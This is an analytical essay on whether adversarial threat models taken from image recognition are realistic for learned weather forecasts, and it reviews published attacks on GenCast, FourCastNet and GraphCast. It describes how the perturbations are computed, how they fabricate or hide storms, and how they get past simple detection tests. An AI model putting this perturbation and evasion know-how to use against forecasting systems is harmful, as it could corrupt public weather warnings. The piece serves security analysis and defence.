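# Are pixel-space adversarial threat models realistic for weather forecasting?

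## How a forecast gets its starting state, and what a pixel-space attack assumes

A computer weather forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and calculates forward from it. For most of the field's history, this meant solving the equations of physics on a grid that covers the globe. In the last few years, weather centres have also begun using learned forecast models, which are neural networks trained on decades of past weather to predict later states of the atmosphere from the present one. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is an intergovernmental body that supplies forecasts to national weather services. Since February 2025 it has run a learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecast System (AIFS), alongside the physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). According to Dance, a data assimilation researcher at the University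 of Reading, AIFS beats the best physics-based models on several measures of accuracy, but both systems still need a starting state from outside.

Someone who can compute how a neural network's output depends on each of its inputs can often find a very small change to those inputs that causes a large error. Researchers first studied this weakness in image recognition, where the inputs are pixels, and more recently in learned forecast models, where the inputs are numbers on a weather grid. A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows, can change and must avoid. The one taken from image recognition lets the attacker change every number on the grid. How realistic that is depends on where the numbers come from.

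### From instrument to warning

An observation is a single measurement not yet combined with others, such as one reading from a microwave instrument on a polar-orbiting satellite. The space agency that runs the satellite calibrates the reading and sends it over dedicated high-speed networks, as Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues (2026) describe in *From space to forecast*. The reading arrives as a radiance, an amount of radiation at one frequency. It typically reflects conditions in a deep layer of the atmosphere, and according to ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on satellite data, any number of atmospheric states could have produced it.

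At the forecasting centre, the reading passes through two stages, which ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) calls preparation and screening. Preparation converts the file format, calculates supporting quantities (such as how strongly the ground below emits microwaves) and attaches an expected error to the reading. Screening decides whether to use it. Some screening decisions concern the reading alone, such as whether its source is on a blocklist. Others compare it with the background, a short-range forecast from the previous cycle that serves as the first guess of the current atmosphere. A background check rejects an observation that is too far from this first guess. Screening also takes the other observations into account, removing redundant reports and thinning dense data. When the software thins clear-sky radiances, it keeps the warmest, because a colder reading may be affected by cloud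 that earlier tests missed.

ECMWF also uses the same comparison with the background to monitor whole instruments. *Behind every forecast* (Dahoui, English and colleagues, 2026) explains that the centre collects these differences over time by instrument and region, and that automatic software flags a source whose statistics drift or jump.

ECMWF receives around 800 million observations a day and, after quality control, makes around 60 million available to its forecasting system, according to Modigliani and colleagues. The system does not necessarily use all of these. *GraphDOP* (2024), a paper on learned forecasting, reports that it used more than 20 million in each 12-hour cycle, or more than 40 million a day at that time. Most observations come from satellites. EUMETSAT, the European agency that operates weather satellites and has an interest in the number, puts the share at more than 95%.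 *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) gives "nearly 90%" on one page and "over 90%" on the next. These percentages are based on the number of observations, not their influence on the forecast. Stations, balloons, ships and aircraft supply far fewer observations but matter more than their share suggests, because they help to calibrate the satellites and anchor the whole system.

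Data assimilation then merges the surviving observations with the background to produce the analysis, a gridded estimate of the current atmosphere. ECMWF's analysis has a horizontal spacing of about 9 kilometres and 137 vertical levels, and both IFS and AIFS start from it. The two systems are closely linked, and ECMWF (2026) upgraded them on the same day in May. The learned model computes the forecast for the coming days from the analysis. National weather services compare the output with other models and decide whether to issue a warning. In its *Forecaster User Guide*, ECMWF tells their forecasters to question results from many sources and not simply to follow the computer.

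Meanwhile, a short forecast from this analysis becomes the background for the next analysis. The satellite reading, and any error in it, would therefore still have some effect after the reading's own 12 hours are over.

### The update equation

The central step of assimilation has a compact form, which the University of Reading (2026) sets out in the standard notation:

analysis = background + K(observations − H·background)

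The background here is a column of numbers, one for every variable at every grid point that assimilation may correct. In operational forecasting, it has on the order of 100 million entries. The observations are another column, with one entry per measurement.

The observation operator, H, turns a gridded atmosphere into the readings the instruments would give if that atmosphere were the true one. For a thermometer, this means little more than interpolating between nearby grid points. For the satellite, it means calculating how much microwave radiation would leave such an atmosphere and reach the sensor. (The full operator is often nonlinear, and H is then its linear approximation.) The term in brackets is the departure, which is the actual readings minus the readings the instruments would have given if the background were right.

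K is the gain, a matrix with one row for each grid value and one column for each observation. Each entry gives the distance that one grid value moves when one observation changes by one unit. The entries come from a second formula:

K = BHᵀ(HBHᵀ + R)⁻¹

The background error is the difference between the background and the true atmosphere. B describes its typical size at each point and how strongly errors at different points are correlated. R does the same for observation errors. If both kinds of error are unbiased and normally distributed, this K gives the estimate with the smallest expected error.

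To see what the matrices do, suppose the background temperature is 10 °C in two neighbouring towns. The typical background error is one degree in each town, and the two errors have a correlation of 0.6. A thermometer in the first town, also with a typical error of one degree, reads 13 °C, so the departure is 3 degrees. The gain for the first town is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, which raises the analysis there to 11.5 °C. The second town has no measurement, but because the errors are correlated, its gain is 0.6/(1 + 1) = 0.3 and its analysis rises to 10.9 °C.

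No weather centre writes K out in full, because with 100 million grid values and 20 million observations it would have about 2,000 trillion entries. ECMWF's method, four-dimensional variational assimilation (4D-Var), searches step by step for the atmospheric state that best fits both the background and the observations over a time window. It also gives less weight to outlying observations during the search, so an observation's gain depends partly on its value. The equation is still a good guide to how the pieces interact.

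It has a consequence that matters for everything an attacker might try. Hold the background fixed, change some observations by an amount small enough to leave the screening decisions as they were, and subtract the old analysis from the new one. What remains is

change in analysis = K × change in observations.

A falsified reading has no other way in during that cycle.

### Perturbations in image recognition

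The attacks on image classifiers had no K to deal with. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, trace the interest in them to a result by Szegedy and colleagues. Szegedy's group took a photograph that a good classifier labelled correctly, changed its pixels slightly, and got a picture that looked the same to a person and that the classifier labelled differently. Later work settled on a standard way to pose the problem:

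choose δ to maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. δ is the perturbation, the list of changes to the pixels, and ε is the limit on its size. Researchers measure this size in several ways; under the simplest, no pixel may change by more than ε. To find δ, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which gives how fast L changes with each pixel, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises L, trims the perturbation back to the limit if it exceeds it, and repeats. Computing the gradient requires white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the network's structure and weights.

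Much of the method's power comes from the number of inputs. Suppose that, for small changes around some photograph, a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with every weight plus or minus 0.001. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing one value by one unit, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, moves the score by 0.001, but changing all of them by one unit, each in the direction the attacker wants, moves it by about 150. The change to the image would still be invisible to the eye.

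A weather grid has even more inputs. The usual test data come from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which is also used to train many learned models. With one grid point per degree of latitude and longitude, a single ERA5 state has 65,160 points and, by Imgrund and colleagues' count, more than 5 million values, or roughly eighty per point. The analysis used for operational forecasts is far larger. The toy classifier's arithmetic applies even more strongly if an attacker can set all of these values, but much of it no longer applies if the attacker can set only a few of them, or can set them only in fixed combinations.

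For images, it is often reasonable to assume that the attacker has full control of the input. A person who uploads a picture to a website that screens for banned content has made the file, which becomes the classifier's input after some resizing and compression. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of spammers who put their advertisement in an image to evade text filters. The spammers build the whole image from scratch, limited only by the range of legal pixel values and the need to keep the advertisement readable.

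Their paper nevertheless criticises this line of research, and the criticism is relevant to weather forecasting. They surveyed the literature on defences against small perturbations and found that well over fifty papers shared much the same rules for the attacker. They could not name one real system whose attacker would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original. The favourite example was a stop sign with subtle markings that a self-driving car misreads, but someone who wants the car to miss the sign can knock it over. For images, then, the main fault was that the rules restricted the attacker for no good reason.

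A limit on the size of the perturbation is better justified for weather, since automatic checks do discard readings that look wrong. But a background check compares a reading with the background, so a false reading can pass without being close to the true one. That makes it nearer to what Gilmer and colleagues call a "non-suspicious input", which only has to pass for genuine, than to an indistinguishable perturbation. The more serious doubt about the weather attacks is that their rules may be too permissive, because they give the attacker control of every grid value, which nobody outside the forecasting centre has.

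### Feature space and problem space

Malware researchers met this difficulty earlier and have terms for it. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) distinguish the feature space, the numbers that go into a model, from the problem space, the real objects those numbers describe. A feature mapping computes the numbers from the object. For a phone app, the object is the program, and the numbers might record which permissions it requests and which system functions it calls. A feature-space attacker chooses numbers that the malware detector would classify as harmless, but a problem-space attacker has to produce a program that yields such numbers and still runs. Such a program may not exist or may be impractical to find, a difficulty known as the inverse feature-mapping problem.

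Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a problem-space attack to state four things: which changes the attacker can make, what the changed object must still do, whether it would look plausible to a person inspecting it, and whether the attack survives ordinary preprocessing. As an example of an attack that fails the last requirement, they cite one that disguised malware by adding entries to an app's list of requested permissions, which a simple filter undoes by removing unused permissions.

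Most of this fits weather forecasting. The objects are the observations, the numbers are the analysis, and the feature mapping is the preparation, screening and update equation that turn one into the other. The changes an attacker can make depend on which instruments or data streams they control. Screening is the processing that an attack has to survive, and the monitoring staff and forecasters are the people who might find the result implausible. Only the requirement that the object keep working has no obvious counterpart, since a false temperature has no function to preserve.

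An attacker who controls a thousand observations can vary only a thousand numbers, which K turns into at most a thousand independent patterns of change in an analysis of 100 million values. False readings can therefore produce almost none of the perturbations that are possible on the grid. The perturbations they can produce may still be harmful.

In another respect, weather is easier for the attacker than malware. Pierazzi and colleagues describe an intermediate case in which the mapping has no inverse but is differentiable, so a gradient computed in feature space can be carried back to the original object. Malware does not normally allow this, but assimilation largely does, except in the yes-or-no decisions of screening. ECMWF already maintains code that carries derivatives backwards through the observation operators, partly to estimate how much each observation contributes to forecast quality.

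### Three places to act

Someone could interfere at three points along the chain from instrument to warning. An observation-space attack changes measurements, at the instrument or on their way to the centre, and its effect must pass through screening and the gain.

A grid-space attack targets a later stage, the analysis. It assumes that the attacker controls the analysis values, which makes it the direct equivalent of changing pixels. It is a feature-space attack, and its mathematical definition doesn't specify how the attacker would gain that control. Imgrund and colleagues, for example, compute their perturbations on the grid but envision an attacker who controls a single satellite. One way to gain control of the grid would be an analysis-feed attack, which alters the finished analysis in storage or in transit to whoever runs the learned model. Assimilation gives no protection against this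 attack because it is already over.

The last place to attack is the finished forecast. Imgrund and colleagues review several earlier studies of wind and solar power forecasting that assumed an attacker could manipulate a forecasting system's output or the past generation data behind it. Someone who can rewrite the output doesn't need to fool a neural network, so the attack doesn't rely on the weakness particular to learned models. Like knocking over a stop sign, it is an easier way to attack the system. Gilmer and colleagues take the existence of an easier way to suggest that the adversarial game may be missing something important about the system's security.

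Whether the pixel-space threat model is realistic for weather then depends on two questions. The first is whether falsified observations, after passing through screening and K, can change the analysis in a way that does the same kind of damage as a grid-space attack. The second is whether anyone can access the finished analysis directly and, if so, would bother to perturb it subtly.

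## The published attacks on the forecast grid and their authors' case for realism

In 2025, three research groups published attacks that compute perturbations of the grid itself, each against a different learned forecast model. All three attacks changed forecasts drastically. Only Imgrund and colleagues, who assume an attacker who controls one satellite, related the size of the perturbation to the errors an analysis normally contains. Most of the case for realism therefore depends on their paper.

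### Computing the perturbation

They attacked GenCast, a learned model from Google that led the field at the time. GenCast takes two states of the atmosphere, 12 hours apart, and predicts the state 12 hours later. It is a diffusion model, so it starts from a grid of random noise and removes the noise in 40 steps, each guided by the two input states. The predicted state then becomes an input for the next prediction, and four rounds give a two-day forecast. Because the noise is random, every run gives a slightly different result. Forecasters run such a model several times to get an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread indicates how uncertain the outlook is.

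The attack perturbs both input states. It needs a score for how far a forecast is from the one the attacker wants, and the problem is then

choose δ₁ and δ₂ to minimise A(f(X₁ + δ₁, X₂ + δ₂)), subject to mean = 0 and standard deviation ≤ ε for every variable

Here X₁ and X₂ are the two states, f is the model and A is the score. For a false gale over London, for example, A is minus the lowest wind speed at any grid point between 51 and 52 degrees north and within one degree of the Greenwich meridian. Lowering A raises the forecast wind over the whole area.

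The usual method follows the gradient of A, but a two-day GenCast forecast involves 160 denoising steps, and computing a gradient back through all of them is impractical. Earlier attacks on diffusion models picked one noise level at random and denoised from there in a single step. This works badly for weather because the input states have little influence on the result at low noise levels, while at high levels their influence is large but depends heavily on the random starting noise. Imgrund and colleagues instead divide the range of noise levels into intervals, draw one level from each, and denoise through them in order. They found that two levels per forecast step are enough, which cuts the 160 denoising steps to 8. The attack then repeats the usual cycle of gradient, adjustment and trimming 50 times, with a new approximate forecast each time.

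When the researchers replaced the approximation with the single-step version, the attack shifted wind forecasts only 59% as much as before and rain forecasts only 34% as much.

To bring a perturbation back within the limits, the attack subtracts its global mean, separately for each variable, and shrinks it if its standard deviation is above ε. The researchers require a mean of zero because someone who controls only part of the data could not easily shift everything in one direction. Both limits apply to the globe as a whole, not to each grid point, so a perturbation confined to 100 of the 65,160 grid points could change each of those by about 25 times ε. The paper's values of ε therefore don't show how large the biggest local change was.

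The attacker needs GenCast's weights, which are public, and must know the two states before the analysis exists, because the falsified data have to be in place by then. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that the attacker forecast the two states from earlier ones and compute the perturbation on that forecast. They do not report how much a small error in the forecast weakens the attack.

### Fabricated and hidden weather

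For the main experiment, the researchers drew 100 cities at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and picked a random time in 2022 for each. They used ERA5 states at one-degree spacing in place of the analysis. For each city, they tried separately to raise GenCast's two-day forecasts of wind, temperature and rainfall. They repeated this at several noise budgets up to 0.25% and measured the effect on the median of a five-member ensemble.

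At the largest budget, the attack added on average 30.7 metres per second to the wind speed (111 kilometres per hour, as a 12-hour average), 24.6 °C to the temperature and 221 millimetres to the 12-hour rainfall. Much less noise was enough to produce a forecast of extreme weather. To set the threshold for "extreme", the researchers took each grid point's largest departure from the usual value for the date in every year of the ERA5 record, found the 99th percentile of these yearly maxima, and averaged the result over the globe. Wind and temperature reached this threshold at a noise level of about 0.08%, and rain below 0.05%. A single global threshold is too high for places with a steady climate and too low for places with a changeable one, but the effects at the largest budget would be extreme almost anywhere.

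Two earlier attacks on diffusion models did much worse. AdvDM, designed for image generators, reached none of the thresholds within the budget. DP-Attacker, designed for robot control, reached only the temperature threshold. The newer attack needed somewhat more noise for cities farther from the equator but stayed within its limit.

The researchers also tried to hide three real disasters by perturbing the inputs two and a half days before each one peaked. GenCast had correctly forecast heavy rain from Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in May 2020, but the attack removed that rain from the forecast for the target region. The intermediate forecast steps showed the storm dropping its rain over the sea and weakening before landfall, so a forecaster who checked them would have found a believable sequence of events.

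The attack on the 2006 European heat wave targeted only the eastern part but removed all of it from the forecast. GenCast predicted 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea at the peak of a record-breaking heat wave, which any forecaster would question. Imgrund and colleagues think that targeting a specific temperature instead of the lowest possible one would fix this. For Hurricane Katrina (2005), they lowered the forecast wind near New Orleans, where the storm came ashore, and raised it at another point on the coast, which moved the forecast track there. The storm's centre of low pressure moved too, although the attack's score depended only on wind.

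The evidence that attacks can fabricate events is much more systematic than the evidence that they can hide real ones. The researchers tested fabrication at 100 randomly chosen cities. They tested hiding on three storms and heat waves that they selected themselves, and reported no success rate.

### From one satellite to a noise budget

Imgrund and colleagues chose ε based on the number of satellites. About 100 meteorological satellites contribute to ECMWF's assimilation, so an average one should account for roughly 1% of the total observation error. Observation errors are usually larger than background errors, so the same share of the background error is a cautious substitute. The team set ε at 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error. It calls this conservative but doesn't explain the step from 1% to 0.25%.

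To estimate the background error in degrees and metres per second, they ran GenCast for a single 12-hour step, compared the result with the ERA5 state for that time, and averaged the squared differences over all grid points and forecasts. If the typical background error for temperature were 1 °C, as in the earlier example of the two towns, ε would be 0.0025 °C.

This reasoning gives every satellite the same share of influence everywhere. The influence depends on the gain, which is high where a satellite supplies most of the information and low where many other instruments measure the same thing. A uniform 0.25% is therefore probably too strict in some places and too generous in others. More seriously, the calculation limits only the size of the perturbation and doesn't address whether one satellite could produce the pattern the attack requires.

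The 0.1% figure in the abstract and introduction is a noise level, but the wording would naturally suggest to a reader that 999 values in 1,000 stay the same. The researchers write in the abstract that their perturbations "change less than 0.1 % of the measurements", and in the introduction that altering 0.1% of the measurements is enough to induce false extreme events. In fact, the attack can change every variable at every grid point, and it changes all of them slightly. The attack on the toy classifier with 150,528 pixel values also needed to change every value slightly.

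### The detection test

Weather centres check incoming data, but Imgrund and colleagues argue that these checks are designed to catch ordinary faults and would miss a perturbation computed to be small. They therefore tested a hypothetical defender who has better information than any real one. They model each value of the analysis as the true value plus a normally distributed error with variance σ², which is constant and which the defender knows exactly. The attacker adds noise with variance ε², so the total variance is σ² + ε². The defender then uses a chi-square test for variance to check whether the total variance in the analysis falls within the range that chance would produce.

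For each target, the researchers took the smallest noise level that produced a forecast of extreme weather and calculated how often the test would detect the attack. It would detect 3.07% of wind attacks, 2.96% of temperature attacks and 0.20% of rain attacks. AdvDM and DP-Attacker need more noise to reach the same thresholds, and the test would detect more than 95% of their attacks, except for DP-Attacker's temperature attacks, of which it would detect 46%.

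These figures cast doubt on what "0.25%" means. The test uses about 5 million values. If they were all independent, the measured variance would typically differ from the true one by about 0.06% through chance. Noise at 0.08% of the standard deviation, the average level needed for wind, would raise the variance by less than one part in a million, because variance is the square of standard deviation. The test could not distinguish such an attack from ordinary data. DP-Attacker reaches the temperature threshold, on average, within the 0.25% budget, and noise of that size would add only about six parts in a million to the variance, which the test could not detect either. Yet the paper reports that the test caught DP-Attacker almost half the time.

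The figures make sense if the percentages refer to variance. A rise of 0.08% is then slightly larger than the chance variation, so a low detection rate is expected. Dividing the total error among 100 satellites also works better with variances, because the variances of independent errors add up, unlike their standard deviations. But 0.25% of the variance is 5% of the standard deviation (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025), which turns the 0.0025 °C of the example into 0.05 °C. The paper's wording suggests standard deviation and its detection rates suggest variance, so the size of the perturbations remains uncertain by a factor of 20. Either size would be too small to see on a weather map, but the difference matters more for the claim that a single satellite could have such an effect.

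If the variance interpretation is right, the most dramatic results would be easier to detect. The low detection rates are for perturbations that only just reach the threshold for extreme weather, whereas the attack that added 30.7 metres per second of wind used the full budget. With the full budget, the rise in variance would be about four times the chance variation, and the test would probably detect it more often than not.

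The test's other weakness is that it treats both the natural errors and the attacker's changes as independent noise, but background errors are correlated in space. In the two-town example, where the correlation was 0.6, the sum of the two errors has a variance of 3.2 and their difference has a variance of 0.8. A perturbation that warms one town and cools the other would stand out more than one that warms both, even though a test of overall variance gives them the same weight. A defender who knew the correlations could look for patterns that natural errors rarely form. Correlation also helps the attacker, because it leaves the simple test with far fewer than 5 million independent values.

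Imgrund and colleagues partly concede this. They note that their attack does nothing to keep the variables physically consistent with each other and that a check for inconsistency might expose it, although natural errors also break these relationships to some extent. They conclude that statistical detection is not a viable defence, but their results show only that one simple test would usually miss the smallest useful perturbations.

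### The reply to the feature-space objection

The researchers anticipate the objection that their attack is a feature-space attack of mainly theoretical interest. They acknowledge that a real attacker would control observations before assimilation, not the grid. They respond that they built the practical limits into the problem. The attacker can only add noise, the noise stays within one satellite's share, and even a defender stronger than any real one misses it. They add that models now in development, which forecast directly from observations, would let an attacker compute gradients for the observations themselves.

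Two further points support their case. A polar-orbiting satellite covers the whole Earth about every 12 hours, so a global perturbation is not necessarily beyond its reach. The agency that operates a satellite could also falsify its own data to harm another country, without having to break into anything. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026), which uses GenCast to generate physically plausible perturbations, repeats the general argument in its review of earlier work, saying that observation noise and assimilation uncertainty make weather models susceptible to small changes in their input.

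All of this concerns the size of the perturbation, its coverage and the chance of detection. It doesn't solve what Pierazzi and colleagues call the inverse feature-mapping problem, because nobody in these experiments looked for a set of readings that assimilation would turn into the computed grid. The damage depends on the exact arrangement of the changes, since random noise of the same size would do little harm, and the researchers assume that the attacker can achieve that arrangement. Their advice to delay large-scale use of learned weather models until the data sources can be fully trusted is hard to justify on this evidence. Their results do show that GenCast itself is highly vulnerable once someone controls its input.

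### Attacks without a noise budget

The other two attacks support that last finding with different models, but their limits have less to do with real weather data.

In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked a version of FourCastNet, an older learned model, with 20 variables on a quarter-degree grid. Their method, Weather Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation Optimization (WAAPO), pulls the forecast towards a complete target map. In the tests, they attacked the 24-hour forecast and used conditions 120 hours after the starting state as the target, so a successful attack would make tomorrow's forecast resemble the weather due in five days.

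With no limits on the perturbation, the falsified forecast came closer to the target than to the weather that followed. Arif and colleagues consider such an attack impractical because a meteorologist would notice the odd starting state. They then restricted the changes to near-surface temperature and, in a further test, to a rectangle over South America. They also added penalties for values outside each variable's usual range and for abrupt jumps on the map. Without the penalty for jumps, the altered rectangle was plainly visible.

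Changing temperature alone worked about as well as changing every variable. The regional attack was less successful because, although it altered the forecast only over South America, the temperatures there did not resemble the target. Arif and colleagues suspect that the model dilutes a local change by mixing information between neighbouring areas. The regional experiment is the closest of theirs to what someone with access to a limited set of data sources might attempt.

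They describe the perturbations as smaller than random noise that barely affects FourCastNet. The perturbations are smaller in total, but they typically change each affected value more than the noise does. They measured total size as the square root of the sum of all squared changes, and found that the regional perturbation was 0.105 times the size of the noise and the temperature-only one 0.565 times. The noise was spread over 20 variables across the globe, while each attack changed one variable, and the regional attack changed it at only about 60,000 of roughly a million grid points. The temperature-only attack therefore changed a typical temperature by about 2.5 times as much as the noise did (0.565 × √20), and the regional attack by about twice as much as the noise.

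The noise had a standard deviation of 0.3. If, as is usual, it was measured in units of each variable's spread, the temperature-only attack typically moved a temperature by about three quarters of the spread of surface temperatures worldwide, from the poles to the tropics, which would be many degrees. WAAPO also leaves wind and pressure unchanged, whereas assimilation tends to adjust related variables together. The penalties make the perturbation smooth, but smoothness alone would not stop a background check from rejecting readings that are several degrees off.

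Arif and colleagues identify the data-collection stage as a place where an attacker could gain access, and they cite past intrusions. A 2014 cyberattack on NOAA, the US weather agency, compromised four websites and temporarily disrupted satellite imagery. Another intrusion, at US telecommunications companies, was unrelated to weather. By their account, neither involved falsified measurements.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025) try to shift the forecast tracks of tropical cyclones. They imagine someone who moves a hurricane's forecast path towards a region full of oil refineries to profit from the energy market's reaction. Their attack, Cyc-Attack, targets Google DeepMind's GraphCast model together with TempestExtremes, a program that searches forecasts for cyclones and joins them into tracks. TempestExtremes applies fixed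 rules, such as a minimum wind speed, and has no usable gradient, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate it and computed gradients through that network.

The first stage alters the finished forecast until TempestExtremes detects a cyclone on the desired track. In the revised version of the paper, the attack then searches for changes to GraphCast's two input states that would produce such a forecast. It can change pressure, wind, temperature and geopotential (a measure of the height at which the air reaches a given pressure), each by up to three standard deviations. Finding a perturbation took about nine minutes on one high-end graphics processor.

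Deng and colleagues tested the full attack on nine-and-a-half-day forecasts of ten major storms. It reproduced 65% of the desired tracks, compared with 4% for the best earlier method. They counted a track as reproduced if at least half of its points matched.

Deng and colleagues could delete Hurricane Zeta (2020) from the forecast completely, but they could not move it a long way, even with direct control of the grid. When they targeted a track that lay on average about 755 kilometres from the original, the original storm disappeared but no cyclone appeared on the new track. At 480 kilometres, the false storm followed the first part of the target track and then strayed from it. The attack succeeded at 240 and 180 kilometres. They suggest that a distant track may need larger changes than the limit allows, and that two input states may not give enough control over a forecast of 38 steps.

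They also tested two anomaly detectors. The first learned the main patterns in unaltered inputs and measured how far a new input departed from them. With the alarm threshold set at the 95th, 98th or 99th percentile of clean-input scores, it flagged 30%, 10% and 0% of the Cyc-Attack inputs respectively. The second learned how to weight the variables from attacks on nine of the storms and was then tested on the tenth. At the same percentiles, it flagged 80%, 70% and 0%, with no false alarms on the clean inputs. With only ten storms, each accounts for ten percentage points. The second detector was also trained on the same attack method it was tested against, so its results may not carry over to an unfamiliar attack.

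A cruder check might have been enough. Deng and colleagues compared the altered inputs with data from 285 cyclones and report that wind and pressure stayed within the observed range, while geopotential "slightly" exceeded it. The excess is considerable when converted to height. The 500-hectopascal pressure level, normally five to six kilometres up, reached about 430 metres above the highest value in the comparison data. The researchers expect that a tighter limit would remove the problem, but it would also reduce how far the attack can move a storm.

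Deng and colleagues don't specify how an attacker would gain access to the input states, and they say they target no particular operational system. The table compares what the three threat models allow and require.

| Attack | What the attacker may change | What the attacker must know | What the attacker must avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imgrund and colleagues, on GenCast | Every value in two successive global states | The model's weights, and the two states or a good forecast of them | For each variable, a global mean other than zero or a standard deviation above ε |
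| Arif and colleagues, on FourCastNet | Every value in one global state; in the restricted versions, only near-surface temperature, worldwide or in one region | The model's weights and the starting state | Values outside the variable's usual range, and abrupt jumps on the map |
| Deng and colleagues, on GraphCast | Pressure, wind, temperature and geopotential at selected levels in two successive global states | The model's weights, both states, and enough output from the tracking program to imitate it | Changes above three standard deviations, large changes far from the old and new tracks, and stray extra cyclones |

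## The case that assimilation removes most of the danger

All three attacks let the attacker choose the change to each grid value separately, at least for some variables or regions. Someone who falsifies observations can't do that. The 0.25% noise budget of Imgrund and colleagues limits the size of a disturbance but not its pattern, and millions of small changes add up in one city's forecast only if they have the right pattern. If assimilation produces a different pattern of the same size, most of the changes' effects will probably cancel.

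### What a false reading can do to the grid

If δy is the list of changes to the observations, with a zero for every reading the attacker doesn't control, then by the update equation the analysis changes by Kδy.

The formula for K also restricts the shapes this change can take. It begins with BHᵀ, which ECMWF describes as the covariances between background errors on the grid and background errors at the observations. Each column of BHᵀ is a map for one observation, with values that are high near the observation and fall with distance as the background errors become less related. Every possible Kδy is a weighted sum of these maps. For a thermometer, the map is a smooth hill, often hundreds of kilometres across. For a satellite radiance, the hill also extends through a deep layer of the atmosphere.

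The maps include variables that the instrument didn't measure. ECMWF builds B with balance operators, which link wind to temperature and pressure approximately as the laws of motion do, so a false pressure reading also changes the wind around it. This helps the attacker by making the result more physically plausible, but it rules out Arif and colleagues' attack on temperature alone.

Assimilation also limits fine detail. ECMWF computes the correction to the background in four rounds, all on coarser grids than the analysis. The finest round resolves waves down to about 80 kilometres. A pattern that alternates from point to point on the quarter-degree grid of Arif and colleagues has a wavelength of about 55 kilometres, so the correction could not contain it. On the one-degree grid that Imgrund and colleagues used, the finest pattern has a wavelength of about 220 kilometres at the equator, so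 this limit would not exclude it.

What matters to the attacker is the effect on the forecast. Let g be the sensitivity gradient, the list of rates at which some forecast quantity (say, the wind over London) changes with each value of the analysis. For small changes, the effect on that quantity is

g · Kδy = (Kᵀg) · δy.

A grid-space attacker can follow g directly, but an observation-space attacker has to follow Kᵀg, and only in the entries for readings they control. If g alternates between positive and negative over short distances, the smooth change that a false reading makes to the grid covers areas of both signs, and the effects largely cancel.

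An attacker who controls a satellite instrument can alter many observations. Modigliani and colleagues count around 90 satellite instruments that supply most of ECMWF's usable data. If these contributed equally to 20 million observations in each 12-hour cycle, one instrument would supply about 200,000. The attacker could then produce at most about 200,000 independent patterns in an analysis of 100 million values, and the true number is lower because neighbouring channels respond to overlapping layers of air.

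### Three illustrations

The following examples use convenient numbers to show how assimilation weakens a false reading. They are illustrations, not estimates for any real system.

Redundancy is the simplest protection. If n independent sensors are in one place and each has the same error variance as the background, the analysis is the plain average of n + 1 values, so falsifying one sensor by d shifts the analysis by d/(n + 1). A sensor falsified by 3 °C shifts the analysis by 1.5 °C if it is alone, but by only 0.3 °C if it is one of nine.

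Untampered sensors some distance away also help. In the earlier example of two towns, each degree of error added to the first town's thermometer reading moved the analysis by 0.5 °C there and 0.3 °C in the second town. With an untampered thermometer in the second town, those figures fall to 0.45 °C and 0.16 °C. Protection therefore depends on the number of good measurements of the same patch of air, which can't be determined from a worldwide count of satellites.

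The second illustration shows how assimilation smooths out local changes. Two neighbouring grid points each have a thermometer. Every error has a variance of one, and the background errors at the two points have a correlation of 0.9. If an attacker raises both readings by 1 °C, each analysis value rises by 1.9/(1.9 + 1), or 0.66 °C. If the attacker raises one reading by 1 °C and lowers the other by the same amount, each analysis value moves by only 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or 0.09 °C. Because the background is rarely wrong in opposite directions at such close points, assimilation treats most of the difference as thermometer error. At a correlation of 0.99, only about 1% of the opposed change would remain in the analysis.

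An attacker who controls both thermometers can compensate for the smoothing by exaggerating. Raising one reading by 11 degrees and lowering the other by 11 shifts the analysis by one degree in opposite directions at the two points. If the target is a perturbation of a few thousandths of a degree, the readings need to be falsified by only a few hundredths. Someone who controls only one thermometer can't do this, because each false degree at the first point raises the analysis there by 0.37 °C and at its neighbour by 0.28 °C, so the two values always move in the same direction. Smoothing therefore forces an attacker with dense coverage to use larger falsifications to create fine patterns, and it prevents an attacker without dense coverage from creating them at all.

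The third illustration is about dimension, the number of values the attacker can set. Suppose the forecast responds in proportion to each change and every grid value matters equally. An attacker who controls 0.1% of the values and changes each by as much as before gets 0.1% of the effect. Recovering the full effect would take changes 1,000 times larger. For the toy classifier, that would mean changing about 150 pixels by 1,000 units each, on a scale that ends at 255.

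In the earlier example, Imgrund and colleagues' full budget came to 0.0025 °C or 0.05 °C per value, depending on how one reads their percentages. A thousand times that is 2.5 °C or 50 °C. A reading wrong by 2.5 °C could pass for a poor measurement, but one wrong by 50 °C could not.

This calculation somewhat understates what an attacker can do, because the budget limits the standard deviation over the whole globe. An attacker who changes only 0.1% of the values can change each by about 32 times as much within the same budget, and gets about 3% of the full effect. More generally, if the patterns the attacker can reach have no special relation to g, the share of the effect that remains is roughly the square root of the share of patterns within reach. For a satellite with 200,000 patterns and a GenCast state of 5 million values, that is 20%. Scaled in proportion, the 24.6 °C that the full-budget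 attack added to the temperature forecast would shrink to 0.8 °C with 0.1% of the values and to about 5 °C with the satellite.

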